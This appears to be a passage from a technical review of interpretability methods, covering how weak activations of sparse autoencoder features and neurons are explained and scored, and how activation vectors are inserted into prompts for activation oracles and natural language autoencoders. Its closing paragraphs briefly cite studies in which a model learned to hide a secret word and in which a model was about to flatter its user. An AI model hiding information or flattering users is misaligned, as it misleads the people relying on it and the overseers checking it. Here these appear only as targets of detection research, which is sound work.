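Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that most activations fall in the lower, less interpretable intervals, but argue that the higher intervals still account for most of a feature's effect on the model. Whether they do depends on how the feature's activations are distributed. In the exponential example, the top 60% of the range contributes only 20% of the total activation, though a feature with a separate cluster of strong activations could be very different.

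The team suggests that weak activations may be inconsistent because the autoencoder learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one. If the direction were tilted 10 degrees toward an unrelated concept, the feature would keep 98% of its response to its own concept (cos 10° ≈ 0.98) but also pick up 17% of the other concept (sin 10° ≈ 0.17). The feature's strong activations would all appear to fit its concept, while full-strength examples of the other concept would appear as weak activations, unless the feature's threshold removed them.

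### Weak activations of the Arabic and DNA features

Bricken and colleagues could check the activations of some features without human ratings, because these features respond to things that a simple program can recognize. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

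The team offers three possible reasons for the weak activations on other text:

- The program that recognizes Arabic makes mistakes, for example on spaces and punctuation within Arabic text.
- The activation reflects the language model's confidence, so weak activations should sometimes be wrong.
- The autoencoder has too few features, so concepts without a feature of their own show up as weak activations of others.

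The figure of 25% is about 190 times the base rate of 0.13%, so even a weak activation is strong evidence of Arabic. This fits the idea that activation reflects confidence, and treating all the weak activations as noise would discard useful information. Some of them may still be accidents of training, since a matching feature from a second model, trained from a different random start, was more specific to Arabic at low activations.

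For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the program made most of the mistakes. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the program's labels often didn't match the feature, but in all but two of the displayed mismatches the feature was responding to a real DNA sequence. The program had missed sequences with spaces, for instance, because it accepted only the letters A, T, C and G. An automated score that relies on a similarly narrow explanation would count some correct weak activations as errors.

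### Explaining and predicting on a scale of 0 to 9

Bricken and colleagues also had Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, explain features and predict their activations as integers from 0 to 9. They drew the examples for both steps from the whole activation range, although the automated procedure lists 13 intervals instead of 11.

| Kind of example | Shown to the explainer | Used for the test |
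|---|---|---|
| Strongest interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| Strongly activating tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The explainer also received a label for each example's interval, the output words that the feature promotes or suppresses most, and eight worked examples with written reasoning. A 0–9 scale can turn everything in the weakest interval into 0, but with the interval label the explainer can still tell that such an example came from the bottom of the active range and not from random text.

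For the test, Claude received the explanation and 60 new examples of nine tokens each. It filled in all 540 activations in one answer, without the interval labels. The team computed the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true activations, and gave a score of 0 whenever Claude predicted the same value everywhere. The many tied zeros could have distorted this measure, but Pearson correlation gave almost the same distributions and conclusions. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons.

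A third of the test examples contained a strongly activating token in a different context. Overly broad explanations score worse on these examples than on OpenAI's mix of strong and random excerpts.

The score combines all the intervals, so it doesn't show how well Claude predicted weak activations. Strong activations are also far more common in the scored examples than in ordinary text. The team tried to correct for this by weighting each example by how common its kind is in ordinary text. Active tokens are so rare that almost all the weight went to the random examples, and many features' scores fell close to zero. With these weights, an explanation that nearly always leads to predictions of 0 scores well, while even a small rate of false alarms lowers the score a lot.

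Consistency across the range doesn't prove that the language model has learned a meaningful concept, because a random network could also score well, as in Heap and colleagues' later experiments. When the weights were shuffled, many features responded to a single token even in their weakest intervals, and the median automated score was higher than for the trained model.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

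Oikarinen and Weng measured effects directly in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by activation, from strongest to weakest, and added up the sizes of the changes. If $I_i$ is the change for the $i$-th image, the share of a neuron's effect that comes from the top $k$ of $N$ images is

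$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |I_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_i|} .$$

The last column of the table shows what this share would be if activations were exponentially distributed and each image's effect were proportional to its activation. In that case, the top fraction $q$ of images would contribute a share of $q(1-\ln q)$.

| Strongest images included | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last group of layers | Exponential case |
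|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 39% | 33% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 85% | 85% |

One popular explanation method uses the 15 images with the strongest activations, which account for about a quarter of one percent of the effect. Their total contribution is small because there are so few of them. Each contributes nearly nine times as much as an average image, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's view that larger activations have larger effects.

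The simple exponential case matches the measurements very closely. This shows that weak activations can produce this pattern just by being common, without being especially important, though it doesn't prove that the assumptions behind the exponential case are right.

The figures don't apply directly to sparse features. Setting a sparse feature to zero affects only the small share of tokens where it is on. If the effect is proportional to activation, the values that a 0–10 scale rounds down to zero would account for 17% of the effect in the exponential example, which is too much to ignore.

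### Explanations with weights

To cover the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. If $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $c_i$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight, the predicted activation is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x) .$$

The concepts come from image labels or from a word list, and SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, supplies the probabilities. A regression on all the training images, including those with weak activations as well as strong ones, finds promising concepts. A search then adds these one at a time, up to ten, as long as each noticeably improves the predictions.

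For one neuron, the explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The ski term adds 2.60 to the prediction for an image that certainly shows skis, and 1.30 for an image with a 50% chance of showing them. As with a simulator's averages, a middling prediction can reflect either a moderately strong response to a concept or uncertainty about whether the concept is present.

Neuron 136's high activations are mostly on images of snow and skiing, and its low ones are mostly on dogs and similar animals. Methods that looked only at the images that activated it most missed the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths. Weak activations seem to have a separate meaning in neuron 136, but in neuron 140 they look more like variations on the same concept, so a rule that treats all weak activations alike would be wrong about one of the two neurons.

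On ResNet-50, the weighted explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Putting the predictions back into the network after fitted rescaling gave ablation scores of 0.073 and 0.022, respectively. The weighted explanations are clearly better, but they still recover little of what the neurons do.

*Beyond Top Activations*, the later study with crowdworkers, includes an automated comparison that limited every method to one concept. The approach fitted to the whole range scored 0.24 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for the best alternative. Most of the original advantage therefore seems to come from listing several concepts with weights, and a smaller part from choosing a concept that fits the whole range.

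In the human part of the study, raters judged explanations from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two vision models. Checking one explanation against all 50,000 images would have cost about $600, so the researchers used importance sampling. They showed raters more of the images likely to affect the correlation, then gave those images less weight to correct for choosing them more often. Raters saw 15 images at a time and selected the ones that fitted the explanation. They were wrong about 23% of the time, so the researchers combined three raters' answers with an estimate from SigLIP. The whole study cost $2,160.

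The best method, again the one fitted to the whole range, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Methods that used language models to describe the strongest images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions were too specific.

Raters judged only whether a concept was present, not how strongly, but this can't explain such low scores. If activations are exponentially distributed, the best yes-or-no label has a correlation of about 0.8 with them, even if the neuron is never completely off. The main difficulty was finding any short description of what activates the neuron.

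### Neurons with different concepts at different strengths

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that the size of an activation can indicate which concept is present. They collected activations on labeled texts, such as news stories about world events, sports, business or technology. They use "neuron" to mean one entry of a layer's output vector, and its value can be negative. Each topic's activations on a given neuron roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different topics often had different centers.

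One neuron in Llama 3.2 3B had an activation near its average for technology text when the text was about computer chips. Its activations were higher for technology stories that were also about business, such as one on Wi-Fi subscription plans, and lower for stories that mixed technology with sports or world events. Haider and colleagues interpret this as the neuron encoding different concepts in different activation ranges. But the high examples are still about technology, so the activations could also vary along a gradual scale that no single topic label describes.

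They tested the idea by trying to make a model stop recognizing one topic without affecting the others. One method zeroed the topic's most important neurons on every text. The other method zeroed a neuron only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that topic. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Target topic, whole neurons | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, range only |
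|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Restricting the change to a range damaged the target topic almost as much as the unrestricted change did, and it damaged the other topics less. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. For the news topics, Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the restriction and to 12.8 without it.

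Part of this advantage would appear even if the ranges had no special meaning, because the method leaves more activations unchanged. Comparing the method with one that uses randomly placed ranges of the same size would show how much of the advantage depends on the concept. The large losses for Llama's other topics suggest that the ranges overlap a lot. If two topics have bell curves of equal width with centers two standard deviations apart, 69% of the other topic's activations fall inside the target's range. If the centers are three standard deviations apart, 31% do.

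The team reports a similar advantage from applying ranges to sparse autoencoder features, so these features may not usually have one clear meaning at every activation strength either.

### Finding the odd one out

An explanation of a feature can fail because the feature is unclear or because the explainer is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. They show a person or a language model five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. They rank the feature's active examples by strength, split them into ten equal groups, or deciles, and take all four active texts from the same decile. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

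People were right 65% of the time on 56 features from a small language model, and 78% of the time for the strongest deciles. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance. For the clearest features, it stayed above 75% even in the lower deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

These results are hard to explain if weak activations are only noise. They are especially relevant to integer scales because deciles extend to much weaker activations than equal intervals do. In the exponential example with 1,000 active tokens, the five weakest deciles all lie below 10% of the maximum, so all their activations would become 0 on a floored 0–10 scale.

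In another version of the test, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile than the other four. If the feature only marks whether one concept is present, the deciles should look alike and accuracy should be near 20%. If it measures the degree of one concept, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighboring ones, and accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the odd text activates the feature more strongly or more weakly than the others.

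Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched neither prediction. The model found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. But when the other four texts were weak, it never beat chance, and it found a strong example among them only about 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features are not both on-off and limited to one meaning, and that there is no clear evidence of features that measure pure degree.

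This lopsided result could arise if weak activations include both real cases of the concept and unrelated text. Suppose every strong example fits the feature's theme but only 60% of the weak ones do, and the judge always chooses a text that doesn't fit, guessing if there are several or none. The judge would find a weak example among strong ones 52% of the time, but a strong one among weak ones only 3% of the time, because the strong example always fits. The real difference is smaller but goes in the same direction.

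The brackets around active tokens could also give away the answer, since strong and weak examples may have different numbers of them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked for this in the ordinary odd-one-out test, on a model that predicts protein structures. Choosing the example with the most unusual number of marks was right 24% of the time, and this cue added about 3 points to the judge's accuracy of 34%. This cue should help whether the odd example is strong or weak, so it doesn't easily explain Llama's lopsided results.

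Paulo and Belrose also tried a small model that compares whole texts by similarity. It could hardly tell the deciles apart, except for the strongest. They think the active token indicates the decile, while the surrounding text is similar at every strength. If so, an explanation of how strength varies would have to mention particular words, not just a topic.

### Comparing two activations

In a ranking test, a judge picks which of two examples activates a feature more, so the test uses activation strength without requiring anyone to write a number. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, make this choice for 1,000 features of vision models, with five pairs of images per feature. GPT-5.6-Terra is given either a written explanation of the feature or example images. The examples may include only the images that activate the feature most,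 or both those and the ones that activate it least.

A ranking test can use differences in activation that integers remove. In the exponential example with 1,000 active tokens, two random active tokens get the same floored integer 36% of the time. A ranking test can still include those pairs, although many of the differences will be too small to have a describable cause. The result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers choose. If one image strongly activates the feature and the other doesn't activate it at all, the test is close to detection. Only pairs in which both images activate the feature show whether the explanation covers strength.

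### What the integers hide in each case

If weak activations are interference, flooring them to zero removes misleading examples without making the explanation worse. But the cutoff at 10% of the maximum isn't based on where interference stops. The feature tilted by 10 degrees responds to the unrelated concept at 17% of full strength, which becomes a 1, and the explainer then has to determine whether that 1 is a real response.

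If weak activations mark milder or less certain cases of one concept, the integers preserve the order of the stronger cases but reduce the faintest to 0. A feature for angry language might respond to "furious" at full strength and to "irritated" at 8%. With "irritated" written as 0, the explainer could reasonably describe the feature as responding only to extreme anger. More levels would help here, because the weak examples support the same explanation as the strong ones.

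If weak activations come from another concept, the loss can be much worse, and more levels solve only part of the problem. Suppose the snow neuron's prompt shows a 9 for skiing and a 2 for a dog. The dog then looks like a weak example of the same concept as skiing, so the explainer may ignore it or look for a theme that covers both. Replacing the 2 with 2.3 wouldn't correct that. The explainer would need to see several weak examples together to detect that they are all dogs.

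The evidence doesn't support one explanation of weak activations for all neurons and features. For sparse autoencoder features, it mostly suggests that weak activations occur on a mixture of unrelated text and real but fainter examples of the main concept. There is better evidence of weak activations on separate concepts for ordinary neurons, as we would expect if autoencoders separate some of those concepts.

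### Strong examples or the whole range

Strong examples are the easiest to explain because they are the most likely to share an obvious theme. But they can make an explanation too narrow, as the human study of vision models found, and they omit any concept that appears only at low activations. Examples from the whole range give better coverage but are harder to summarize. If 40% of the weak examples don't fit the main theme, an explanation that covers every example may be vague.

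Sampling from "the whole range" can also produce very different sets of examples, depending on the method. In the exponential example with 1,000 active tokens, only about one active token in 850 is in the top tenth of the range, so a random sample would almost never include one. Sampling from equal intervals of the range, as in Anthropic's study, includes far more strong activations than random sampling would, while sampling by deciles or other quantiles includes mostly weak ones.

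In their study of failed explanations, Kim and colleagues divided each feature's active examples into four equal groups by strength and took five from each. In the exponential example, a floored 0–10 scale would show no activity in the two weakest groups, which are 10 of the 20 examples.

Quantile sampling therefore needs a finer scale, marks on every active token, or a label for each group. Grouping and labeling the examples by strength seems the most useful, because it also lets the explainer look for a different theme in each group. Oikarinen and Weng describe an earlier method for vision models that divides a neuron's range into five parts and explains each separately, but the result can contain 15 concepts and is hard to understand. To keep the explanation shorter, the explainer could describe the strong examples first and add a second description only if the weak ones have a clear theme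 of their own.

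## Explaining activations without writing them as numbers

A language model turns every token of its prompt into a vector before its first layer. Researchers can therefore insert an activation vector directly instead of writing it as integers. But most of these methods rescale the vector first, which discards its length, and some start from a vector that never contained an activation strength.

### How a vector goes into a prompt

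Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, insert vectors into a model without training it further. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2B, a small open model:

1. They take the feature's direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active.
2. They write a prompt that asks for the meaning of the word "X" and starts the answer with "The meaning of the word "X" is".
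3. In an early layer, they replace the model's internal state at each "X" with the feature's direction, multiplied by a number called the scale.
4. The model finishes the sentence. Its later layers process the inserted vector much as they would process a word, so the answer can describe what the vector represents.

Later methods train the model for this task. Li and colleagues replace a token's initial vector with a feature's direction and train the model to write the feature's known description. LatentQA (2024) trains a model to answer questions about inserted activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends this to about a million varied training examples. Its prompts contain one placeholder per inserted vector, followed by a question such as whether the original text was positive.

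### What the length of a vector records

A feature's direction is the same whether its activation on a token is 0.3 or 8. An explanation based only on the direction therefore involves no rounding, but it uses no evidence about which words activate the feature strongly.

The model's full internal state at a token does contain strengths, because it is roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Suppose only two features are active, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Activations of 8 and 2 give the vector (8, 2), and activations of 4 and 1 give (4, 1). Dividing each vector by its length turns both into (0.97, 0.24), so the difference in overall strength is lost. Activations of 8 and 4 become (0.89, 0.45), which can still be distinguished from the other two. Rescaling a full state therefore removes only its length and keeps the ratios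 between activations at full precision.

Discarding the overall length of an activation vector is a milder loss than rounding every activation to an integer. Most current language models also rescale each token's state before a layer reads it, so the subject model makes limited use of that length.

### Rescaling before insertion

Activation oracles discard the length completely. If $h$ is the oracle's own state at the placeholder and $v$ is the activation to insert, Karvonen and colleagues compute

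$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} .$$

The fraction has length 1, so the inserted part always has the same length as $h$. If $h$ has length 10, then (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (6, 8). This is meant to let one oracle accept vectors from different layers and sources without separate tuning. When the team replaced the state, as LatentQA does, instead of adding to it, the activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 or 100,000, depending on the layer. Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces the state, but it also normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a constant.

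The lost length matters most when the vector is a difference between two models. To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the oracle the results for the first ten tokens. The formula above gives a difference of length 0.1 and one of length 10 the same length when they are inserted. The oracle can describe the kind of change, but its input doesn't directly show how large the change was or on which of the ten tokens it was largest.

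Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter that transforms the vector before insertion. The simplest useful version is

$$f(v) = \alpha\, s\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + b ,$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$ and the vector $b$, and the researcher chooses the scale $s$. They generate a description at each of six scales and keep the one that scores best.

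| Method | Vector inserted | Rescaling | Original length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Feature direction | Multiplied by a scale from 0 to 200 | Replaced by the researcher's choice |
| Li and colleagues | Feature direction or full state | None in the training formula | Can reach the explainer |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Full states or differences | Set to the length of the placeholder's state | Lost |
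| Pepper and colleagues | Feature direction, topic vector or full state | Set to length 1, then multiplied by a scale | Lost |

Li and colleagues' method is the exception, but they trained its explainer on feature directions, whose lengths don't represent how strongly a feature is active on any token. Nothing in that training would teach the explainer to treat a longer vector as a stronger activation.

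### What happens when the length changes

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the effect of length with 32 scales between 0 and 200. At low scales, the model gave contradictory explanations of the same feature. At high scales, it gave generic ones, such as a word or phrase that refers to something specific. The best scale differed between features and was often around 30–50.

A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the inserted vector. If the vector is short, these additions swamp it. If it is very long, they barely change it, and the model can't combine it with the rest of the prompt.

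So the description changes with the vector's length, but the changes don't show how strong the activation is. A shorter vector for "angry language" can produce a fluent description of something else rather than "mildly angry language".

Training makes the descriptions more stable. Pepper and colleagues give an example that they chose as a striking one, a feature that activates on code for handling events:

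| Scale | Untrained | Share of texts that activate the feature | Trained adapter | Share of texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound | 0% | Event listeners and callback functions | 100% |
| 2 | A device that detects and reports an event | 17% | Code defining an event handler or callback | 98% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% | Code defining an event-handling function | 100% |

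The percentages come from generation scoring, in which a language model writes short texts that fit the description and the researchers count how many activate the feature. Across many features, the adapter also gave accurate descriptions at more of the six scales than the untrained method did. The largest scale is about 11 times the smallest, which is close to the ratio between a 10 and a 1 on OpenAI's integer scale.

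This stability makes the descriptions more reliable but less informative about strength. If a vector gets nearly the same description at every length, a reader can't tell its length from the description.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) strengthened the vector inserted into an activation oracle. This improved overall results only slightly, but raised a score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. If the inserted vector is perpendicular to the placeholder's state, it contributes half of the combined squared length at normal strength and 80% at double strength. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models tend to give tokens roughly equal weight, so a single token that holds all the evidence needs to be strengthened.

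All three tests treat length as a setting to tune, and none requires the model to report how strong an activation is. Dividing all vectors by the same reference length, such as the average for their layer, would preserve differences in strength, and the model could be trained to report them. Another option would be to rescale each vector as now and write its original length in the prompt. That would bring back a printed number, but only one per vector instead of one per token for every feature.

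### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so training doesn't need labels for individual features.

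This could in principle reward descriptions of strength, but the usual measure of closeness ignores length. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward for an activation $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat z$ as

$$r = -2\,\big(1 - \cos(z, \hat z)\big) ,$$

where the cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors. This equals minus the squared distance between them after both are scaled to length 1. The reward is 0 for the right direction, −2 for a perpendicular one and −4 for the opposite one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an equivalent objective without the factor of 2. A description that leads to the right direction gets the full reward even if the reconstruction is ten times too long.

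Bauer and colleagues report that the original method inserts activations with a fixed scalar and that the results are quite sensitive to its value. Even if some information about length survives that step, the first model is not rewarded for mentioning it.

The reward depends on the relative strengths of different concepts, but leaving out a weak activation lowers it only slightly, as with correlation scores. In the earlier example with activations of 8 and 2, a description that conveyed only the stronger feature would have a cosine of 0.97 and a reward of −0.06. With activations of 8 and 4, the same omission would give a reward of −0.21.

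A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Initial training on ordinary descriptions and a penalty during reinforcement learning keep the text in fluent English.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that receives the activations at 12 consecutive tokens and reconstructs the last activation. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The second model recovered about 80% of the activation's variance from these descriptions, but a model trained on just the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, recovered 64%. Much of the reconstruction could therefore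 come from quoted text rather than an account of what the activation represents. The paper's other evaluations didn't suggest that this was a major problem yet.

### Comparisons with labels written from examples

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared their explanations with Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2B. They checked by hand 100 features where Llama 70B had flagged a disagreement between the two.

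Under a forgiving standard, the vector-based explanation alone was correct for 33 features, and Neuronpedia's label alone was correct for 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The Neuronpedia labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few of the strongest examples.

The two standards differ partly over activation strength. For example, one feature was strongest on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's label correctly named "compile", while the vector-based explanation gave the word's broader meaning. The broader meaning covers the synonyms but doesn't show that "compile" activates the feature much more than they do.

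Pepper and colleagues ran a larger comparison using generation scoring, with six candidate descriptions per feature for every method. The fairest baseline is the original label plus five paraphrases, since six copies of one label offer no choice.

| Model and features | Original label | Label and paraphrases | Untrained insertion | Best trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 36.6% | 41.1% | 30.1% | 47.6% |
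| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | 50.8% | 56.1% | 36.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | 50.0% | 60.4% | 48.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 32.6% | 39.1% | 28.5% | 38.9% |

The adapter did clearly better on the 70-billion-parameter model and about equally well on Gemma. It also did better on detection for the largest model, where the best adapter had an F1 of 0.76 and the paraphrased labels had 0.70. For Llama Scope features on the 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter and the original labels tied at 0.722.

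These results show that inserting vectors can produce better descriptions than existing labels, but they don't show that it preserves activation strength. Generation scoring counts a text as a success if the feature activates on it at all, so a weak activation counts as much as the feature's maximum.

Li and colleagues' simulation scores depend partly on strength, but mostly on finding the right tokens. Untrained insertion scored 0.364 even after they kept the best of five scales, while their best trained explainer scored 0.456. The comparisons here never test one explainer on the same activations both as integers and as an inserted vector, so they don't measure the effect of avoiding integers.

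The trained methods also lose some of the same information as earlier methods. Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues both train on labels written from activating examples. If those labels leave out what a feature's weak activations have in common, the model learns to leave it out too. Errors in single labels matter less. For example, one label described a feature as computational terms, but Li and colleagues' explainer correctly described it as phrases that mark a contrast, such as "rather than".

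### Access, training and false descriptions

Inserting a vector requires access to a model's internal computation, which commercial interfaces don't normally allow. Any language model, including one much stronger than the subject model, can read a printed list of activations. Vector insertion works best when the explainer is the subject model or a closely related model. When Li and colleagues tested explainers on full internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 0.497 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.211. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.338, even after the team trained a conversion between the two Llama models' vectors.

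Training takes fairly little compute. Karvonen and colleagues used about 10 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter oracle and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Pepper and colleagues' adapters took 4–6 hours to train on one GPU for the smaller models, and 9–15 hours on three GPUs for the largest.

False descriptions are harder to deal with because they are as fluent as true ones. In Pepper and colleagues' adapter, the vector $b$, which is the same for every input, accounts for about 85% of the improvement in training loss. Given a zero vector as input, the adapter still produces a plausible, generic description. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict how replacing an activation would change an output. Qwen3 8B was exactly right 64.0% of the time with the activation in its prompt and 59.9% of the time when trained without it, so most of its success came from the surrounding text.

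Repeated sampling can catch some errors. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word that a model had learned to hide, and 46.6% of single answers were right. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases qualified.

An oracle's probabilities can also contain information that its answers leave out. In a test of whether a model was about to flatter its user, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Researchers could use the same gap for a graded estimate of activation strength, if inserting the vector preserved its length.
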